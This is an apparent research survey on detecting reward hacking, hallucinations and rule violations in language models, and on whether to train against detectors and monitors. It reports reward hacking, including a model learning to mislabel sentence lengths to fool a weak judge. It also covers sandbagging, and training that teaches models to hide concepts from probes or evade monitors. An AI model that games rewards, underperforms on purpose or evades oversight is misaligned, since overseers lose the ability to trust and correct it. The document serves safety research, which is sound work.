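### Reading training logs for the start of reward hacking

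In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an LLM judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and the score becomes the reward. The policy may then learn to exploit the judge's biases. A detector for this is hard to test because in an ordinary training run nobody knows which bias the policy exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second looks for a single planted feature. The policy receives

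$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The planted features were particular words or phrases, a warm conversational tone, self-praise and a fixed format.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions, adding one bias at a time to the reward. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking, in which the total reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model apparently produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

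Wang, Hao and colleagues track the average gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. They date the start of hacking to the first training step where both exceed set thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they try twelve combinations, take the most common result as the reference step, and report the earliest and latest results as a range. Biases that tended to accompany good answers early in training generally emerged sooner. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to emerge on both kinds of task.

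The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log after the run. It can see each prompt, answer, training step, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the planted bias. The agent samples answers from early, middle and late in training and looks for a habit that has become more common. It then writes code to count how often the habit occurs at different steps, narrows the search to the period when the count rises, and reads high-scoring answers from that period. Finally, it reports a starting step with evidence, or ends without an alert if the evidence supports no suspicion. InfoRM's outlier measure can also show when hacking starts, but it needs a specially trained reward model, whereas this agent needs only the log.

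In one health run, the agent noticed that late answers often closed with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. It measured the phrase's frequency at several steps, scanned the period of fastest growth, and reported step 91, which matched the reference step exactly.

The table compares the agent with two alternatives based on the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, a general coding agent, which was given the same log and allowed to write its own analysis scripts. The other is a fixed monitor that reads three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The figures for the agent and Claude Code are averages over repeated trials.

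| Training run | Reference step (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, chosen words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, chosen words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
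| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |

The agent's estimate fell within the range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Its largest error against a reference step was in the format run, where the habit spread gradually and the starting point is debatable. The fixed monitor's failures suggest that this kind of hacking is hard to recognise from isolated answers, since a friendly closing line looks harmless until someone notices that nearly every answer now has one.

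The agent can still search badly. During development, a version based on another model compared only the first and last steps of a run. It correctly concluded that the policy was hacking its reward, but it estimated that the hacking began at step 631, while the reference step was 116. Strict limits on the number of searches often caused similar delays, because the agent identified the hacking only once it was widespread.

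Its diagnoses were also less reliable than its dates. It labelled the "feel free" run as excessive length, even though it cited that phrase as evidence. A version based on a different Qwen model labelled the same run as self-praise, and labelled the real self-praise run, on health questions, as a formatting habit. Developers would therefore have to read the evidence as well as the label, or they could correct the reward for the wrong bias.

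All six runs in the comparison contained reward hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the resulting habits were visible in the text. If a policy learned to make weak arguments sound convincing, the signs would be harder to see.

### Flagging invented facts

Detectors of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model, have a longer history. One well-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

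$$H = -\sum_m p(m)\,\log p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the estimated probability that an answer has meaning $m$. If ten sampled answers all give the same birthday in different words, $H$ is zero. If they are spread evenly over five birthdays, $H$ is about 1.6, and the system flags the answer as unreliable. But a model that gives the same wrong birthday every time also gets a score of zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations. It is also expensive, since each check requires several extra answers.

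Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get training examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each such item in a model's answers as supported or not. For each token $i$, the probe takes the activations $h_i$ at a late layer and computes

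$$p_i = \sigma(w^{\top} h_i + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each cell shows the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, followed by the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows results with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained along with the probe.

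| Test material | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71; 39% | 0.87; 65% | 0.90; 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60; 26% | 0.87; 65% | 0.91; 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81; 55% | 0.95; 86% | 0.98; 95% |

Only the simple probe leaves the model unchanged. Adapters alter what the model writes, although Obeso and colleagues used a KL penalty to make this effect very small, with little loss of accuracy. Errors in the training labels limit both kinds of probe. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as errors.

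Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to replace suspect answers with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use. The probes also target single items, so they may miss a sentence that links two real people by an event that never happened.

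For short answers, a simpler signal may work as well as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the average probability a model assigned to its own words. On trivia questions, this confidence score was the better detector in the five largest of the seven models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe. The models were small and mostly old, and the training set had only 500 questions. But Obeso and colleagues also found that, with Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of uncertainty about the next token slightly outperformed the simple probe on trivia. The simple probe was clearly better on trivia with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and it was better on long answers with both models. Probes can also give a warning before the model writes its first word, when there is no output on which to measure confidence.

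A probe can detect hallucinations using the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, fed one model's answers to a second model and trained a detector on the second model's activations. It located the start of a hallucination at least as well as a detector trained on the first model's activations, in some cases even when the second model was smaller. This would let an outside group check a system whose internal state it cannot access. However, the experiments used small models, and the detectors missed most of the starting points.

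Accuracy on test data can overstate how well these detectors work in use. The probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026), which also reads a separate model, had an AUC of 0.89 overall. Its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar gap. Its probe for Google's Gemma 3 12B had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data in which another model had already marked out each claim. In live use, an additional probe had to find the claims, and the model had since been trained further. The detectors then caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct.

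### Training a model to report its own violations

A detector can also be a second output from the model being checked. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after answering a user. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. A lie detector used as a training penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward for any answer it flags.

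The reward model for confessions is itself a proxy, and a policy might learn to exploit it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct program for a hard task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then earns more on average. The confession reward model might also accept a false denial half the time. But the model can support a true admission by showing how it cheated, and if the reward model accepts that more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it.

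OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted poorly, and the model being trained learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting broken instructions, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the trained model admitted nearly all of its violations. This is good evidence for the argument, although the violation was easy to verify once the confession pointed it out.

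Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average false negative probability of 4.4%. This is the share of all test cases in which the model broke its instructions and did not admit it. The share of violations that went unreported is higher, because the 4.4% also counts the cases where there was nothing to report. If the model broke its instructions in a fraction $q$ of cases, the miss rate among violations is

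$$\frac{0.044}{q}.$$

If half of the cases contained violations, the model would fail to report 8.8% of them, for a true positive rate of about 91%. If a tenth of the cases did, it would fail to report 44%, and the true positive rate would be about 56%.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. Confessions are therefore a better check on deliberate shortcuts than on honest errors, including many hallucinations. In later tests by Barak and colleagues, training made admissions clearer on most evaluations but apparently not on one for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. There the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was avoiding a limit on its score. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer the confession's questions honestly and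 leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Training a model to confess fits only loosely under keeping the system. It leaves the reward for answers unchanged, but the same network writes both the answers and the confessions, so the training changes the model's weights. It also leaves in place the incentive that advocates of changing the objective want to remove. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it. The training needs no record of which answers broke the rules, so developers could add it to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and collect reports from all of them. So far, OpenAI has tested it only on a small scale.

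### Is flagging easier than fixing?

Much of the case for detectors assumes that flagging a failure is easier than fixing it. Experiments on hallucination mostly support this. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to find errors planted in factual text and in records of agents' work. On text about real people and things, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 84%, while most scored between 50% and 70%. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%. Nearly all the models did much worse when they had to identify the wrong words and correct them. But flagging was still hard, particularly in the agent records, where the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

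Goodfire's system also failed to fix many of the errors it detected. After a probe flagged a claim, the model tried to correct or withdraw it. It corrected 22% of the flagged hallucinations, withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Since the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations, the system dealt properly with about a third of the total. Roy and colleagues tried to correct answers more directly, by shifting the model's activations along the direction that their probe associated with hallucination. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. They made the shift at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might do better, but the direction may also help to identify errors without causing them.

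These experiments are about repairing individual answers, which may require knowledge the model lacks. Repairing an objective can be easier, as with Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers.

A theorem about image classifiers tests the assumption more exactly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Classifiers that resist such alterations are hard to build, so many researchers tried instead to detect altered inputs, which they expected to be easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked.

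Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs. A classifier is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it gives the right label to every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\epsilon$. The theorem turns any such detector into a classifier that is robust on the same images at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

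1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. The search in the second step will always find something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ it finds satisfies

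$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \;\le\; \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon,$$

so it lies in the region where the detector never gives a wrong label. The label is therefore correct. Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two codewords. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

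The second step is impractical because there is no efficient way to search the vast space of possible images. Tramèr still considers the result informative, because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A very strong detector would therefore imply a surprisingly strong classifier. He checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One paper claimed 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier at that distance achieved about 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them with attacks designed to defeat them.

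The theorem shows that letting a system reject inputs gains at most a factor of two in distance, plus a reduction in computation. That reduction may matter a great deal, since a detector that runs in milliseconds is useful even if the equivalent classifier could never finish its search. The theorem allows for good detectors, but it implies that if robust classification at a given distance is impossible even with unlimited computing time, so is robust detection at twice that distance.

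Tramèr's theorem carries over to language models only loosely. The proof needs one correct label for each image and a measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that even attacks that paste a patch onto an image lack a suitable distance. There is no agreed way to measure how far an answer with an invented citation is from a sound one, and a question can have many good answers. A search for the nearest unflagged answer could easily return one that is fluent and false. The theorem also concerns the worst alteration an attacker could find, whereas invented citations are not usually selected to evade a probe. If developers keep a detector out of training, its accuracy on ordinary failures is therefore a reasonable guide, and the theorem gives little reason to distrust it.

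The parallel is closer when something does search for outputs that get past the detector, such as a user trying to evade an alarm or a training algorithm that gives unflagged answers a higher reward. Accuracy on ordinary failures is then weak evidence that the detector will catch these outputs, and developers need to test it against deliberate attempts to evade it.

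## The case for using detectors to select or train models

Once a detector has flagged a failure, developers can train the model until the flags stop, discard the model and train another, or leave training alone and keep the detector as a check. In the first two cases, developers are searching for a model that passes, and researchers disagree about how much they can search before passing is no longer evidence that the model is free of the failure. Researchers have argued about this mostly in blog posts and comment threads, often about worse failures than padding, such as a model that deliberately deceives its developers.

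### Objections to training on a detector

The best-known objection comes from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training on a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

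In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on any technique that reveals that process. Developers need those techniques to detect misbehavior, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. He called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique", a name that is still used.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains how training could hide a concept from a probe, which looks for the concept along one direction in a model's activations. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe finds the concept of race, but thinking about race still helps the model predict text. Training can then move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't read, which avoids the penalty and keeps the benefit. The pressure to hide the concept comes from its usefulness, so the pressure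 should be weaker where the model can do the task just as well without it.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the objection for language models but describes a design that might avoid it. In Byrnes's account, the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and reward directly changes only the desires. Someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward depends on reading a belief, but the bad feeling does not directly change that belief. An AI with this design could have a detector that reads its beliefs, and the detector's output could be used to train only its desires. Byrnes doesn't consider the design safe as it stands. If the system found a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the detector, the reward would still make that plan more likely in future.

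Mowshowitz's rule lets developers train on a model's visible behavior. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that this is dangerous too. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers may fix some errors, but they can also make the software fail silently, which improves the dashboard without helping customers. He argues that RLHF has the same problem because it rewards whatever looks good to a person. In one case, a neural network learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Such training removes some problems but makes the rest harder for developers to see and therefore to correct.

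A commenter replied that if RLHF does some fixing and some hiding, the fixing might be enough, depending on how hard the problem is. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems anyway, for commercial reasons, so safety researchers gain little by working on them. That is a reason for researchers to spend their time elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the training fails. His pessimism rests more on his belief that trial and error is almost certain to fail for AI with general, human-level abilities.

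Wentworth's argument also counts against changing the objective, at least when the change means penalising a failure someone has noticed. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review of the dispute, he would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal directly into the model. Nobody can do this yet, and the review describes it as close to intractable.

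### Accepting or rejecting finished models

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott proposed using a detector only to accept or reject models after training. He used an example to show why this can be quite different from training on the detector, though many people assume it is just a milder version.

Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces a sound model, meaning one whose aims match what its developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of sound models and 10% of flawed models pass. But a tiny change to the weights of any flawed model that fails the test would make it pass.

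Suppose the developers add a penalty for failing the test. Training can avoid the penalty by making that tiny change, without making the model sound. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is not evidence of soundness, and the chance that the model is sound stays at about 10%. MacDermott calls this result probable rather than mathematically guaranteed, because it depends on the path that training takes.

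Now suppose they leave the test out of training and run it once at the end. If the model fails, they throw it away and train a new one with another idea picked at random. Out of 100 models trained in this way, the average results are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Flawed models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All models | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the models that pass are sound. In symbols, Bayes' rule gives

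$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.18} = 50\%.$$

The test is as easy to fool as before, but nothing in training has pushed the models towards fooling it.

The improvement from 10% to 50% costs extra training runs. Let $N$ be the expected number of runs until a model passes. The first run always takes place, and with probability 0.82 it fails and the developers are back where they started. So

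$$N = 1 + 0.82\,N, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N = \frac{1}{0.18} \approx 5.6.$$

An unlucky team could need many more. The chance of having no passing model after ten runs is about 14%.

MacDermott draws an analogy with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it almost certainly speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. Passers-by who speak no French look up the translation, so a correct answer no longer identifies a French speaker.

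The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of ideas are sound, and sound models are only twice as likely to pass as flawed ones, the odds that a passing model is sound are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2 = \frac{2}{99},$$

or a probability of about 2%. With pass rates of 90% and 45%, say, a model would pass after 2.2 runs on average, so the developers would quickly have a model that they had little reason to trust. MacDermott accepts that selection does little good in such a world, although several independent tests could together be as good as one excellent test. Two independent tests, each as accurate as the one in his main example, would raise 1% to 45%. The developers would then need about 56 runs to find a model that passed both.

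### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each training idea as having an independent 10% chance of success. But people who develop these ideas read each other's work and share mistakes, so the ideas may well succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no idea works and a 20% chance that half do. Each idea still has a 10% chance of success on average, but if none works, the developers will keep training until a flawed model happens to pass. If half work, a passing model is sound 90% of the time. The overall chance of ending with a sound model is therefore 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, instead of 50%.

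In this version, a pass on the first run still means a 50% chance that the model is sound, but a pass on the fifth run means slightly less than 10%, because the four failures before it suggest that nothing on the list works. Developers who select models this way should therefore count the models they reject.

Retraining must also be affordable. A reply to MacDermott on the Alignment Forum describes a scenario in which training runs cost $10 billion each and an organisation might discard several before giving up on the approach. An organisation that can afford only one run has no other models to choose from, so it can only raise the chance that the first one is sound. Selection is far cheaper when developers restart only the last stage of training or work with small models.

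Repeated selection can also make a test less reliable. The developers in MacDermott's argument pick ideas at random and stop at the first pass, whereas real developers use earlier scores to design the next attempt and aim for the highest score they can get. He acknowledges that this is closer to training on the test, but he thinks it does much less damage in practice than training does.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide some evidence on this point in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods, applied them to a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on a single processor, and used the scores on three to five benchmarks to devise the next attempt. A method received an overall score of zero if it did not beat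 the untrained model on every benchmark.

The winning score for each failure was the best of about 150, and Chen and colleagues note that this biases it upwards, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, their improvement did not generalise. When they worked with several, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they needed another check that had not influenced the choice. They used an audit made up of simulated conversations, and the chosen methods again did better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

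This is good evidence that selection can still work under heavy use if developers have several different tests and save a fresh one for the end. But benchmarks could already measure all ten failures well. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be a harder case. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that models should face more scrutiny after more rounds of adjustment, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they test many hypotheses at once.

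### When training on the test does better

The Alignment Forum reply disputes MacDermott's conclusion more directly. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flawed})}.$$

Every quantity on the right depends on how the developers train their models. Training on the test usually makes the test less informative, which lowers the last fraction. It may also increase the share of sound models, which raises the second-to-last fraction. In MacDermott's example, the last fraction falls from 9 to 1 and the share of sound models doesn't change, so training on the test is necessarily the worse choice.

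Suppose instead that training on the test raised the share of sound models from 10% to 30%, and the share of flawed models that pass from 10% to 30%. Out of 100 models, 27 sound ones and 21 flawed ones would pass. A passing model would then be sound 56% of the time, slightly better than MacDermott's 50%, and the developers would need about 2.1 runs to get a passing model instead of 5.6. If the share of sound models rose only to 15%, a passing model would be sound 35% of the time, and the developers would do better to keep the test out of training. If training made the test completely uninformative, more than half of all models would have to be sound to beat MacDermott's 50%.

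Whether training on a test can help this much may depend on when it happens. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a more capable one could easily fool, much as some tests of character work on children but not on adults. A penalty applied early might therefore steer the model towards good aims before it could fake them. The reply also questions how much it matters that passing and failing models are close together. If the rest of the objective already favours the failing model by ten units, a penalty of one unit will hardly move training towards the passing one. The penalty does harm when the rest of the objective scores the two almost equally.

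*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. AI companies often train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then use further reinforcement learning to make it more capable. According to this argument, the first stage removes the obvious bad behaviour but leaves subtler kinds, which the second stage is then more likely to reinforce because they earn reward. The two arguments differ on whether early training changes a model's aims or only its outward behaviour, and the answer probably varies with the test.

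Training on some tests is harmful at any stage. The reply's example is a test that a model passes by confessing very few mistakes. A mostly sound model with some faults would fail if it reported them honestly, while a deceptive model could pass by admitting nothing, so a pass could be evidence that the model is flawed. The reply proposes using a good detector mainly on trial runs, to identify and drop bad training ideas, because this wastes fewer runs than trying ideas at random until one passes.

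### Is reading a model's internals a special case?

The dispute revived in early 2026, when critics attacked Goodfire for investing in using interpretability during training. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* says the company aims to see what a model would learn from a piece of training data and intervene to change what it learns. Nanda defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He also worked on the penalty and screening experiments of Wong and colleagues.

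Nanda argues that all training pushes a model towards some proxy for the behaviour people want. By convention, developers accept training on a model's behaviour but object to training on its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, and thinks experiments have to settle which proxies are safe. Internals could also help reveal things that are hard to tell from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

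He expects training to favor whichever way of earning the reward is easiest to learn. If a model can earn its reward only by defeating the detector, the detector must be extremely robust. If honest work also earns the reward, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning to work honestly. The task therefore matters as much as the detector, which suggests that penalties are most dangerous when the model cannot succeed honestly.

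How the verdict enters training may also matter. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"*, the pseudonymous author williawa imagines a model that writes 32 answers, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking. Training then reinforces the other 16. Because the probe is accurate, nearly all of these are honest, and perhaps one is a hack that the probe missed. Training would therefore mostly strengthen honest work, but it would also strengthen the missed hack, which is the weakness that Byrnes admits in his own design.

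Developers could instead add the probe's reading directly to the loss, so that the training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the reading. The easiest way to lower the reading is then to rotate the activations slightly without changing the behaviour. williawa expects this version to fail, and concedes that the case for the safer version probably doesn't hold for a superintelligent system that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

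Nanda worries most about a detector that developers keep updating. If they train on a frozen probe, they can probably build a new one afterwards that still works. If they rebuild the probe every 100 steps and keep training against it, they put pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe. He adds that, unfortunately, rebuilding the probe would probably also make the training more effective. He presents all of this as intuition that researchers still need to check.

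### Keeping a detector in reserve

Bronson Schoen, in a comment on Nanda's post, denied that critics were applying a special standard to internals. His concern is having a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check earlier stages of the process, first the chain of thought and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to disguise its activations, and they have no earlier stage left to check.

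He also thinks companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, when they should first show that it doesn't. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, which won't necessarily all fail at once. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a more complex probe or one for a different concept may still work. He thought outside researchers could easily test whether a technique teaches models to hide things. He also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that examining a model's internals was a reliable check, and he didn't trust any existing lie detector.

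Both positions allow training on some detectors and holding others back, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes. Ideally, the easiest way to evade one detector used in training would trigger another, and several more would be kept out of training. The benefit of adding detectors depends on how much their misses overlap. If two detectors each catch 90% of failures, 1% of failures escape both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Training on one detector tends to leave the failures it misses, so a second detector's accuracy on those failures matters more than its overall accuracy.

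The proposal also includes gentler responses than a penalty. Developers can close the loophole that the model exploited or screen out the flagged answers. They can also ask an LLM judge to describe the misbehaviour in general terms, then turn that description into a principle and train the model to follow it. The general principle is meant to also discourage versions of the misbehaviour that no detector has caught. However, the proposal generally advises against deploying a model caught plotting against its developers.

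More tentatively, the post suggests that developers with enough varied detectors might safely train on all of them. A commenter objected that developers would need a held-out detector to tell whether they had produced good behaviour or well-hidden bad behaviour. The post's author replied that people can judge some training methods by reasoning about them, and that parents seldom hold back lessons in good behaviour in order to test their children later, though the author admits the analogy is imperfect. The objection is hard to escape because, without a held-out detector, developers have no measurement that could show their reasoning is wrong.

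*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, published in July 2026, similarly argues that no proxy is off limits in principle, provided that developers keep other measures that are not correlated with it. Its version of the rule comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who would keep at least one test out of training and avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for that test.

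The July post likewise favors training on probes over training on the chain of thought. Developers can keep other probes in reserve, built from different data or at different layers, and train new ones once the model is finished. But if training removes a piece of reasoning from the written text, no monitor that reads the text will find it, whatever its instructions. People can also read a chain of thought directly, whereas they need a tool to interpret activations.

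However, a penalty based on a probe also changes what the model writes, so it could mislead people who read the text. The post distinguishes two ways detectors can be correlated. They may share blind spots from the start, or they may start with different ones and get worse together when developers train a model on one of them. Developers can look for shared blind spots by running both detectors on known failures. To test for the second kind of correlation, they have to train a model on one detector and see whether the other gets worse too.

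## Does changing the objective remove a failure or move it?

Flaws in a reward can be correlated, just as detectors can. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user, and these qualities often occur together. Correcting one bias can therefore lead the model being trained to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) called this "bias substitution" and asked how developers could distinguish it from a real repair.

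A second case comes from interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into readable features, have a well-documented flaw. Researchers have tried both a detector for the flaw and a new objective that reduces it, and they have measured what the new objective made worse.

### Subtracting one flaw from a reward

Lamparth and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as its length, how confident it sounds and how far it agrees with the user. They take a fixed set of answers, the audit set, and find the weights $g_1, \dots, g_K$ with which a sum of the features best reproduces the reward model's scores. To correct the reward $\tilde R$ for feature $i$, developers subtract that feature's share:

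$$M_i(\tilde R)(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

For example, if the fit gives one point per hundred words, the corrected reward deducts that amount. On the audit set, the weight for length is then exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. A test for length bias on the same answers is therefore guaranteed to pass.

However, the retrained policy writes different answers from those in the audit set. Length may relate differently to the other features in these new answers, so the corrected reward may still depend on length, or depend more heavily on something else. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define the outcome by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it carries no information about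 the true reward once the other features are known.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

Overcorrection can happen because the developers subtracted too much, or because the feature carried real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a full explanation. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the correction with only a fraction of $g_i\phi_i$ subtracted. If some fraction improves the true reward, the original correction was too large. If none does, the feature was partly useful and rescaling won't help.

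### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Most benchmarks for reward models, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, score them on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set.

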